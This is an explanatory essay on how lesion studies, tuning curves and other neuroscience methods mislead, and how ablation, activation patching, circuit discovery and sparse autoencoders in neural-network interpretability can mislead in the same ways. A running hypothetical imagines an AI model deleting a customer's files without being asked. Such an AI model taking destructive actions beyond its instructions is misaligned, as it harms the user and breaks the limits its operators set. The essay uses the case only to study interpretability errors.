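# Neuroscience methods that produced convincing but false accounts of mechanism, and what they imply for neural-network interpretability

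## From measurements to a claim about mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the components inside a trained artificial neural network produce its outputs. Neuroscientists have long studied brains with the same aim. Researchers in both fields record the activity of single parts and compare it with what the whole system is doing, and they disable parts to see what goes wrong.

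In neuroscience, some of these methods have produced convincing but false explanations. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied a range of standard techniques to a computer chip that engineers already understood. Other researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity. Critics of brain imaging have also objected to inferring a person's mental process from which brain area is active. Interpretability researchers use close relatives of all these methods, so they may make the same errors.

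Suppose a company's AI assistant deletes a customer's files without being asked. An engineer looks inside the model and finds a component that was unusually active just before the deletion and is also active on texts about urgent deadlines. She now has an explanation, that the model deleted the files out of something like haste, and the company may well retrain the model based on it. The explanation could be right, but so far she has only a measurement and an interpretation that fits it.

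### Plausible and faithful explanations

The engineer's story is a mechanism claim, a statement that a named part of a system does a named job in producing a behaviour. "The hippocampus forms new memories of events" is another. Such a claim can be wrong about the part, the job, or whether the job contributes to the behaviour at all.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who hear it, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation, because legal consequences depend on it.

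Jacovi and Goldberg reject checking an explanation by asking people whether it looks right, because people who could answer would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They are just as wary of judging an explanation by its usefulness, and they illustrate why with an imagined system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. The system highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

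They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough for a human to follow leaves something out, so for some inputs it will not match what the model does. The useful question is how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that a description of what a component does is a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and that interpretability researchers have commonly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions.

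### Measuring and altering a brain

The brain's signalling cells, called neurons, send signals as spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. A fine electrode near a neuron can detect individual spikes. Because a neuron's spikes look much alike, researchers usually work with its rate, the number of spikes it produces per second under given conditions.

A tuning curve is a plot of a neuron's firing rate against some variable. An experimenter might show an animal a bar of light at many angles and average the response of one neuron in the visual part of the brain at each angle. If the curve peaks at vertical, she will say the neuron is tuned to vertical bars.

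Electrodes require surgery, so most studies of healthy people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen rather than spikes. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, fresh blood flows to the patch over the next few seconds, so the signal is late and indirect. It is also coarse. Software divides the scanned volume into voxels, blocks typically a few millimetres across, each containing a very large number of neurons. A typical analysis compares the signal during two tasks in each of many thousands of voxels separately, then colours in those where the difference passes a statistical threshold.

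Recording and scanning leave the brain as it is. A lesion is damage to part of the brain, or the removal of that part. In people, lesions come from strokes, injuries and medically necessary surgery, and researchers study which abilities the patient has lost. In animals, an experimenter can choose where to make the lesion.

Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment on larval zebrafish that combined recording with lesioning. Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues moved a striped pattern under each fish, which made it swim as if to hold its place in a current. They imaged nearly all the neurons in its brain and mapped those whose activity correlated with forward motion, backward motion or swimming. Then they used a laser to destroy small groups of similarly tuned neurons. Destroying some of these groups weakened the fish's swimming, as expected, but destroying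 one area that researchers had thought important for swimming and posture made the fish swim more often.

### Measuring and altering a neural network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are intermediate results that the network computes afresh for each input.

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each piece of text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. These additions come from attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and from blocks of artificial neurons, in which each neuron produces a single activation. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to the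 final prediction.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the network's activations. A good score means that the information can be read from the activations, but it does not show that the network uses it.

Single neurons are awkward objects of study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this: it re-expresses the activations as a few active items from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers call each item a feature, and usually label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the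 quantity that training minimises as

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the original list of activations, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ its reconstruction, $\mathbf{a}$ the activity of the dictionary items and $\lambda$ the price of using them. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards sparseness. Neither term measures whether a human would find the items meaningful, or whether the network computes with them. The reconstruction is also lossy. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items. The model's ability to predict text fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

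Other tools change the network's computation. Ablation, the equivalent of a lesion, replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input to see how this affects the model's answer. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another, usually between inputs that differ in only one respect. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" are pasted into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the pasted values carry information about which country is in question. The test can't detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

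One formula covers both operations. Let $F$ be some number that describes the output, for instance the probability of the word "Paris", let $o$ be the component's normal value, and let $\tilde{o}$ be the replacement. The effect of the component is then

$$\Delta F(o) = F(do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

where $do$ marks a value that the experimenter has forced. The result depends on the choice of replacement as well as on the component, which is easy to forget when only one number appears in a paper.

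A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out one behaviour. Researchers usually find circuits by patching or ablating many connections and keeping those that affect the behaviour. They often call a circuit "faithful" if the network gives nearly the same outputs when only the circuit is left working. This meaning is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because matching outputs do not establish what each part of the circuit does.

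Zhang and colleagues compare methods and rate probes as weak evidence about causes, and interventions and circuit discovery as strong evidence. The ranking seems right, though incomplete. They add that interventions can create artefacts and that circuits are sensitive to the choice of inputs.

### Four inferences

A researcher has to take a further step to get from any of these measurements to a claim about mechanism. Four such steps occur in both fields.

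1. From failure after removal to function. A patient cannot speak after damage to some region, or a network can no longer add after the ablation of one attention head. The researcher concludes that speech, or addition, is the job of the missing part.
2. From a response to a role. A neuron's activity rises and falls with the angle of a bar, or a feature is active on texts about deadlines. The researcher concludes that the part is there to detect angles or deadlines. Tuning curves lead to claims of this kind, and so do feature labels and successful probes.
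3. From a significant result to a real effect. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if one at least as large would turn up less than one time in twenty where no real difference exists. A researcher who finds a significant voxel or component then concludes that something is going on there. How many other places she tested matters a good deal.
4. From activity to a process. Earlier studies associate a brain region with fear, the region is active in today's volunteer, and the researcher concludes that the volunteer is afraid. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. The researcher takes the region's role as settled and uses it to say what is happening in a particular case.

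The engineer with the deleted files could easily make all four. She infers her component's role from the texts that activate it, then infers haste from its activity on the day of the deletion. If she compared thousands of components to find it, the match may be due to chance. If she ablates it and the deletions stop, she will probably take that as proof.

### A radio and a microprocessor

Nobody has a correct account of how a brain or a large language model works, so we can't check such conclusions against one. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, faced the same problem while studying apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. The field was producing about 10,000 papers a year, but understanding did not seem to grow with them. To test biologists' approach on a problem with a known solution, he imagined how they would try to repair a broken transistor radio with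 about a hundred components.

They would start by obtaining a large supply of identical working radios, Lazebnik supposes, and would sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios at close range with metal particles and study the ones that malfunctioned. Someone would find a wire whose loss stops the music. The wire connects the radio to a long extendable object, which the field would name the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would then discover a graphite object, the Really Important Component, and show that some radios play without the extendable one. The dispute would run until somebody noticed a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. (Presumably these are two aerials and a waveband selector.)

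In Lazebnik's satirical thought experiment, the biologists would end up with a complete catalogue of the radio's parts, their connections and the effects of every removal. This would help them find and replace a burnt-out component, which is visibly damaged, but not repair a radio with several adjustable components out of tune, because mistuned parts look normal and sit in their normal places. A trained repairman could still fix it. Lazebnik attributes this to the engineers' language, a standard circuit diagram with quantities attached, and he wanted biology to develop something similar.

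Jonas and Kording put the idea of a test on a known system into practice. They thought a radio was much too simple to stand in for a nervous system, so they chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip used in the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casing of several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the wiring. The reconstruction contains 3,510 switching transistors and is accurate enough for a simulation of the chip to run the original games.

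The study uses three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the "behaviours" of this organism. Nobody plays them, because the simulator is too slow and lacks the hardware for the controls. Each behaviour is ten seconds of a game starting up, a little over 250 frames.

Within those limits, the simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, and the experimenters can interfere with any of them. They counted a transistor's change from off to on as a "spike". They made tuning curves by comparing each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. They also averaged the switching over whole patches of the chip to imitate coarse signals such as fMRI's. To imitate lesions, they forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of the game.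 A part that is stuck on is not quite the same as a missing part, and one frame is a crude measure of behaviour, but the same procedure covers every transistor on the chip.

The argument from chip to brain is that a method which cannot explain the easier system deserves little trust on the harder one. The chip is easier in most respects. It is small and free of random noise, and it has one type of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. But Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammalian brain has far more specialised regions than the processor. A method that depends on specialisation might therefore work better on a brain.

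The chip is valuable because it has a ground truth, a correct account of how it works that does not come from the methods under test. Computer engineering students learn this account. The chip repeats a short cycle in which an instruction fetcher gets the next instruction from memory and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. Registers, which store one byte each, hold the data in use. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the signals connect two registers to the arithmetic logic unit, which adds their contents. A later instruction may write the sum back to memory.

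Each module can also be explained in terms of its parts. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made of adders for single bits. These are made of logic gates, each consisting of a handful of transistors. An engineer can state how each module's output depends on its input, and could build a replacement from that description alone. The games are not part of this explanation because they are programs in memory, and the same circuits fetch and decode instructions and add numbers whichever game is running.

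## What removing a part shows about its function

Written out, the inference from failure after removal to function is short:

1. With the part in place, the system produces the behaviour.
2. Without the part, the system no longer produces it, though it still does other things.
3. Therefore the part's job is to produce that behaviour.

The first two lines show that the behaviour depended on the part under the conditions of the experiment. Word processing also depends on a computer's power cable, but word processing is not the cable's function. To infer the part's function from this dependence, the researcher needs two more premises, which often go unstated.

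Inferring a part's function from the effects of removing it depends on two premises. The first is that the removal takes away only the part's own contribution, so the other parts go on working as before and the damage adds no disturbance of its own. The second is that the behaviour that fails and the behaviours that survive differ in a single computation. If a patient can't speak but can still hum, chew and write letters, he has lost something that speech requires and those activities don't. That could still be many things, and the lesion is more informative when there are fewer possibilities.

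### Lesions on the chip

The processor experiment breaks both premises, and because engineers know how the chip works, the consequences are easy to see. When Jonas and Kording forced each transistor on in turn, 1,565 of them made no difference to any game. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped exactly one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the 3,510 transistors on the chip, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

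Removing any one of these 186 transistors stopped one game but left the other two running. A neuroscientist who found a patch of tissue whose loss abolished one behaviour and spared two others would have a publishable result. By that standard, the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, a conclusion that Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". All three games run on the same circuits, and the pattern would be unlikely to carry over to other games.

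The other counts don't reveal much about function either. Removing a transistor from the clock, the instruction decoder or the path to memory could stop everything, so a total failure doesn't show which of these the transistor belongs to. The 1,565 transistors whose removal did no harm may still be used, because the test ended at the first frame and would miss a circuit that a game needs only later.

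The kind of damage also matters. A transistor is a switch between two wires. For many transistors on this chip, one of those wires leads to ground, so a switch stuck closed holds the other wire at zero volts, and every circuit that reads that wire receives a constant and often false signal. Some of the failures probably came from this added signal rather than from the loss of the transistor's normal function, but the counts can't distinguish between the two causes.

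### One wire, two false conclusions

A small calculation shows how a general-purpose part can look specialized. Suppose two programs share an adder for three-digit binary numbers. The adder works column by column from the right, as in decimal addition by hand, and when a column overflows, a carry wire passes a 1 to the next column. Program A computes 3 + 1 (011 + 001 in binary). The rightmost column overflows, so the program needs the carry wire. Program B computes 4 + 1 (100 + 001), and no column overflows.

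| Carry wire out of the rightmost column | Program A (3 + 1) | Program B (4 + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 5 |
| Cut, so that it always reads 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Stuck on, so that it always reads 1 | 4 | 7 |

An experimenter who cuts the wire sees program A fail and program B survive, and reports a "program A wire". A colleague who holds the wire on, as in the chip study, sees the reverse and reports a "program B wire". Both are wrong, because any program whose numbers need a carry uses the wire. If program B computed 5 + 1 instead, cutting the wire would break both programs, and the wire would seem necessary for computing in general.

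The part falsely appears specialized here for two reasons. The programs use different numbers, which has nothing to do with how the adder divides up its work, and the result depends on the value the experimenter leaves on the wire after the damage.

Lesions can still be informative if the experimenter chooses the inputs. Suppose she cuts the wire, then feeds the rightmost column each of its four possible pairs of digits while keeping the other columns at zero. The sum comes out wrong for 1 and 1 and right for the other three pairs. From this she can conclude that the wire transmits the overflow of that column, which is true and fairly precise. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the lesions in their own experiment would have meant more if the processor had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step, or if they had controlled the exact code it was running.

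That reply seems correct to me as far as it goes, but it asks a lot.

The experimenter could pick those four pairs only because she already suspected that the device adds in columns and carries. Jonas and Kording similarly say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They also think it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a behaviour that uses only one aspect of the brain.

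### Howls, double dissociations and silenced songbirds

In *The Brain as an Engineering Problem* (1961), the psychologist Richard Gregory warned against misreading the effects of lesions. A radio may howl when a resistor is removed, but this doesn't show that the resistor's function was to suppress howling. Neurophysiologists of the time were naming "suppressor regions" of the brain on similar evidence. The howl is produced by the rest of the circuit operating without the resistor, and may reveal very little about what the resistor does in the intact radio.

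Neuropsychologists often rely on a stronger pattern, the double dissociation. One patient loses ability A and keeps B, while a second patient, with different damage, loses B and keeps A. This rules out the explanation that A fails first simply because it is harder. Neuropsychologists have traditionally concluded from this pattern that A and B depend on separate modules.

The adder shows that a double dissociation doesn't prove there are separate parts. Cutting the carry wire breaks program A but not B, and jamming the same wire on breaks B but not A. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a less contrived case in an artificial neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Some damage impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and other damage did the opposite, although the network had no separate components for the two. A double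 dissociation is still evidence that the two abilities have different requirements, but it is weak evidence that the system has a part for each.

The effect of disabling a brain area also depends on whether the disruption is brief or permanent. *Acute Off-Target Effects of Neural Circuit Manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared the two. Briefly silencing motor cortex in rats badly disrupted a learned movement, and briefly silencing an area called Nif in songbirds badly disrupted their song. After permanent lesions of the same areas, both skills came back on their own. The paper traced the discrepancy in the birds to a downstream song-control area, which malfunctioned when its input from Nif suddenly stopped and returned to normal within days. Brief silencing, the cleaner and more modern technique, had therefore made Nif look essential to a song that the birds could produce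 without it.

### What goes in place of the missing part

Ablation in a neural network avoids some of these difficulties because the researcher can remove exactly the component she wants and the weights stay fixed. But later components still take a list of numbers of a certain length as input, so she has to replace the removed component's output with other numbers.

Setting a component's output to zero is often not a neutral change. If the output normally varies between 38 and 42, zero is a signal that the rest of the network has never received, much like the carry wire stuck on. The component's average output is closer to normal, though it may not match any real input. A value taken from another input is one the network does produce, but it belongs to a different sentence, so the network computes on a mixture of the two.

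In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested two well-known circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. One circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other picks the right name, Mary, after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". To knock out a circuit, they replaced its internal values with those from a slightly altered sentence, for instance one with 1901 in place of 1973.

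Knocking out either circuit, by replacing its activations with those from an altered sentence, did more damage than knocking out the entire model the same way. The anomaly disappeared when zeros were used instead. A likely explanation is that replacing everything amounts to running the model normally on the altered sentence, whereas replacing only the circuit leaves the model with pieces of both sentences, which can push its answer further off. Whatever the cause, if removing everything does less damage than removing a part, the size of a knock-out effect can't measure how much of the task a circuit performs.

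### Later layers that compensate

Compensation produces the opposite error, where an important part looks unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's addition to the residual stream, by itself, raises the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and the rest of the network runs without it.

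"The Hydra Effect" reported that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the score of the model's preferred word by less than the layer's own contribution, even though ablation may also break later layers that rely on it. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one contributed more than it had in the intact network. For example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. Some late blocks of neurons that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

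McGrath and colleagues reduce the effect to a toy model. An output $y$ is the sum of a component $x$, which normally copies the input $u$, and a backup $f$:

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the intact system, $x$ produces the entire output and $f$ contributes nothing. If $x$ is set to zero, $f$ acts as a backup and supplies $u$, so the output doesn't change. A researcher who ablated $x$ would conclude that it has no role.

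Researchers who had earlier seen backup components in GPT-2 Small suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components on its own, which would reward redundancy.

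The study is limited to one model, one kind of task and whole layers. The compensation it found is also incomplete, so ablations still provide some evidence of what a component does. More worryingly, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, the false negatives fall on the parts that an investigator most wants to find. The engineer therefore can't rule out her suspect component just because the model still deletes files after she ablates it.

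### Removing a whole circuit

Researchers can account for backup components by looking for the complete set of components behind a behaviour and testing that set. Shi and colleagues developed three strict statistical tests for this.

- Equivalence: on a random example of the task, the circuit running alone should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse.
- Independence: after the circuit has been knocked out, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
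- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection on a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers that other researchers had compiled from a written program. Their true circuits are known, which makes them a useful check on the tests, and both passed all three. Researchers had discovered the other four circuits in trained models. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The year circuit and the name circuit from GPT-2 Small, both standard examples in the field, passed none of the tests.

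A circuit can fail the strict tests, which set an ideal standard, and still be mostly right, so Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The year and name circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Knocking out any of the four discovered circuits did more harm than knocking out an equally large random selection from the rest of the model. The discovered circuits therefore included parts that mattered to the behaviour, but did not identify them precisely. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the connections in the year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

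A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no discrepancy, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one. None of their tests checks what the parts of a circuit compute, and quite different circuits may fit the same behaviour.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Engineers usually want to locate a behaviour so that they can change it, and they may take a successful change as proof that they found the right location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced correctly.

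Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate a fact. In one of their examples, the model completes a sentence about the city of the Space Needle with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies internal values from the clean run into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Layers that restore a lot of it supposedly carry the fact. Hase and colleagues changed facts with ROME, which alters the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME's designers had chosen the layer from average tracing results.

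If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

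Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average success scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and a second model. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

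They interpret this to mean that tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the network, while editing shows where an intervention can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. If they are right, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored before. Similarly, if a company retrains one part of its assistant and the deletions stop, it has found a useful fix but may not have found the cause.

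### Patching one direction

Whole layers and attention heads are crude units, because a network can spread a concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction in a component's activations, meaning one weighted combination of its neurons, and leave the rest alone. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length one, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ changes the activations to

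$$\mathbf{h}_B + (\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_A - \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

One way to find $\mathbf{v}$ is distributed alignment search, which trains the direction until patching it changes the model's answer as desired.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong with a network small enough to check by hand. The network has one input $x$ and three internal units with values $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals the input. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if activated, but no input activates it. The third alone carries the input to the output.

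When the network runs on 1, its internal values are $(1, 0, 1)$. Patching in a run on 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes them to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch succeeds completely because the output matches that of a run on 5, yet it leaves the third unit unchanged, which is the only unit that determines the output in an unpatched run. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which can change the output.

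Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction in a block of neurons that earlier research had found unimportant for the task. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire block, which contains the direction, slightly increased the preference (an effect of −8%). When they removed the portion of the direction that has no connection to the output, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A genuine direction should have kept most of its effect, because the removed portion can't influence the output. The same removal reduced the effect of a direction trained in the residual stream only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

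They propose that dormant pathways also explain the results on editing. A small change to a layer's weights can activate such a pathway and change the model's answer, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

Researchers still dispute whether "illusion" is the right word. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the three-unit network are artificial, because choosing different axes for the same internal space turns the supposedly illusory direction into the one the network uses to compute its output. They reply that in a real model the new axes would have to mix activations from different components. They also consider whether the block really does contain two representations of the concept that normally cancel out. They find this implausible because, by their argument, it would have to be true of nearly every block of neurons between two components that exchange the information.

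The problem found in these experiments persists, though they date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that were small or old even then. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how often patching a trained direction changes a model's answer more than patching the whole state that contains it. Across 78 tasks in six small language models, directions trained with distributed alignment search had the larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations.

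Their explanation starts from a sum. Split an internal state into two parts at right angles to each other. As long as the patch is small enough for the network to respond roughly linearly, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\text{effect of the whole} \approx \text{effect of the part} + \text{effect of the rest}$$

Patching part of the state can therefore change the output more than patching all of it only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. If the output of the three-unit network were four times the second unit plus the third, instead of twice the second plus the third, its normal behaviour would be the same, because the second unit is always zero. But the patch would now give $4 \times 2 + 1 = 9$, a change of 8, while patching all three units changes the output by 4. The rest of the state accounts for the difference of −4. A training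 objective that rewards a larger effect will favour such directions, even if they have little to do with the network's ordinary operation.

In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a model has to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Replacing the model's whole state at the verb, at layer 10, moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire input did. Patching the trained direction at the same place moved it 86% as far. Across all the maps, much of the excess ran through attention, because the patched direction made later heads attend to a position they would otherwise have largely ignored. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess.

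They also trained the same method to match the effect of the whole state instead of pushing the answer as far as possible, and most of the excess vanished. This was expected, since they had trained it to match that effect, but it supports their point because a number that changes with the researcher's chosen target can't by itself measure what the network does.

The full maps cover only small models, and the checks on four larger ones were too few for a statistical test. The comparison also doesn't prove that a trained direction is meaningless where it outperforms the whole state. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Grant and colleagues showed in the same year that interventions can push a network into internal states it doesn't normally reach and activate hidden pathways, which is consistent with these results.

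The remedy takes an investigator little compute, since patching the whole state requires no training and only a few runs of the model per example. Researchers who rank these methods have often already had the result of that patch. On CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by the size of their effect, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps, they found that this lead consisted of the excess, and that the method had not picked out better locations.

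## What a response shows about a part's role

Lesions and patches disturb a system in order to study it. Recording is gentler and much more common, and its usual product is a tuning curve. A neuroscientist whose curve peaks at vertical bars might go on to make any of these claims:

1. Variation: the neuron's average activity changes with the angle of the bar.
2. Information: someone who saw only the neuron's activity could guess the angle better than chance.
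3. Use: the brain works something out about angles by means of this neuron's activity.

A tuning curve that isn't flat shows that a unit's average response varies with the stimulus, at least for the stimuli in the experiment. The response must then carry some information about the stimulus, because a response that is more common at one angle is evidence for that angle. But the curve is a poor guide to how much information the response carries. For example, a unit might produce either 0 or 2 spikes, with equal probability, when a pixel is dark, and always 1 when the pixel is bright. The average is 1 in both cases, so the tuning curve is flat, yet a single spike count identifies the brightness with certainty.

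A unit's activity can vary with an input and carry information about it without the network using that unit. In a three-unit network from Makelov and colleagues' study of misleading patches, an input $x$ gives the units the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the first unit has no connection to the output. The first and last units have identical tuning curves and carry the same information, so a probe could read $x$ perfectly from either. A researcher would have to look at the weights or intervene to find out that the output depends on only one of them.

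### Transistors tuned to brightness

Jonas and Kording made their tuning curves while the chip started up *Space Invaders*, the game with the most even spread of brightness values. For each pixel, they counted how often each transistor had switched on during the previous 100 time steps, then averaged the counts at each level of brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single peak and others had more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording drew this distinction by eye.

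"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" shows five transistors whose switching varies with the brightness of a pixel, though none is directly related to that brightness. The paper suggests that this tuning may reflect differences between stages of the game, but doesn't test it. As an invented example, suppose the start-up has two stages of 100 pixels each, and a transistor's switching depends only on the stage. If one stage has more bright pixels than the other, the switching will still correlate with brightness.

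| Stage | Dark pixels | Bright pixels | Switches per 100 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the memory | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Drawing the screen | 30 | 70 | 4 |

Over the whole recording, the transistor averages $(90 \times 20 + 30 \times 4)/120 = 16$ switches before a dark pixel and $(10 \times 20 + 70 \times 4)/80 = 6$ before a bright one. It appears to be tuned to dark pixels, although within each stage the number of switches doesn't depend on brightness. An experimenter could remove this false tuning by comparing dark and bright pixels within one stage, but only if she knew the stages existed.

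Even after controlling for stages, the tuning would be ambiguous. Jonas and Kording point out that a neuron can be tuned to a quantity because it computes that quantity, or because it lies upstream or downstream of the computation. The tuning curve could look the same in all three cases.

### Matching activity to the chip's own signals

No engineer would look for brightness in the processor's transistors, because the processor works with bytes, addresses and instructions, and a separate graphics chip produces the picture. Neuroscientists often have better reasons for the variables they choose. Jonas and Kording concede that tuning curves are arguably more justified in the brain because its areas are more strongly modular. But they add that this may be an illusion, since careful studies have found very mixed responses within single areas.

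I think the objection considerably weakens the tuning-curve demonstration. It has less force against another of their analyses, which compared the chip's activity with signals its designers had built into it.

For this analysis, Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors over the first 100,000 time steps of *Space Invaders*. They arranged the recording as a large table $X$ and approximated it by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

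$$X \approx WH$$

One of the smaller tables holds a few patterns of activity over time, called components. The other shows how strongly each transistor contributes to each component. Jonas and Kording used six components because they judged by hand that six was the most interpretable number. They then correlated the components with 25 signals of known purpose, which gives 150 correlations, and displayed some that were particularly interpretable.

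Some of the matches were good. One component followed the clock, the pulse that keeps the chip's parts in step, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third followed the read-write line, which indicates whether the processor is reading memory or writing to it. Neuroscientists usually take such a match as a sign that the variable matters to the brain. That conclusion would be correct for the processor, which can't work without its clock or its read-write line.

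Even so, the matches explained very little. Circuits with different jobs switch in time with the clock, so a component that follows it could include parts of any of them. The read-write match shows when the processor writes to memory, but not which byte it writes, where the byte goes or which instruction caused the write. Nobody could build a replacement module from such correlations. Jonas and Kording also started with 25 signals whose purposes they knew, whereas a neuroscientist would have to guess what to compare the six components with.

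Part of the shortfall may come from this particular analysis. The recording covered only the start-up, so it missed anything the chip does later in a game. The method was also linear, while transistors have important nonlinear relationships, and it was not designed to find the chip's hierarchy of parts within parts. Jonas and Kording list these limits and suggest using the chip to test better methods.

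### Rhythms and predicted influences

Averaging over patches of the chip gave signals that looked quite like recordings from a brain. Different regions had different rhythms, and the power of the signal fell with frequency $f$ roughly as a power law:

$$P(f) \propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

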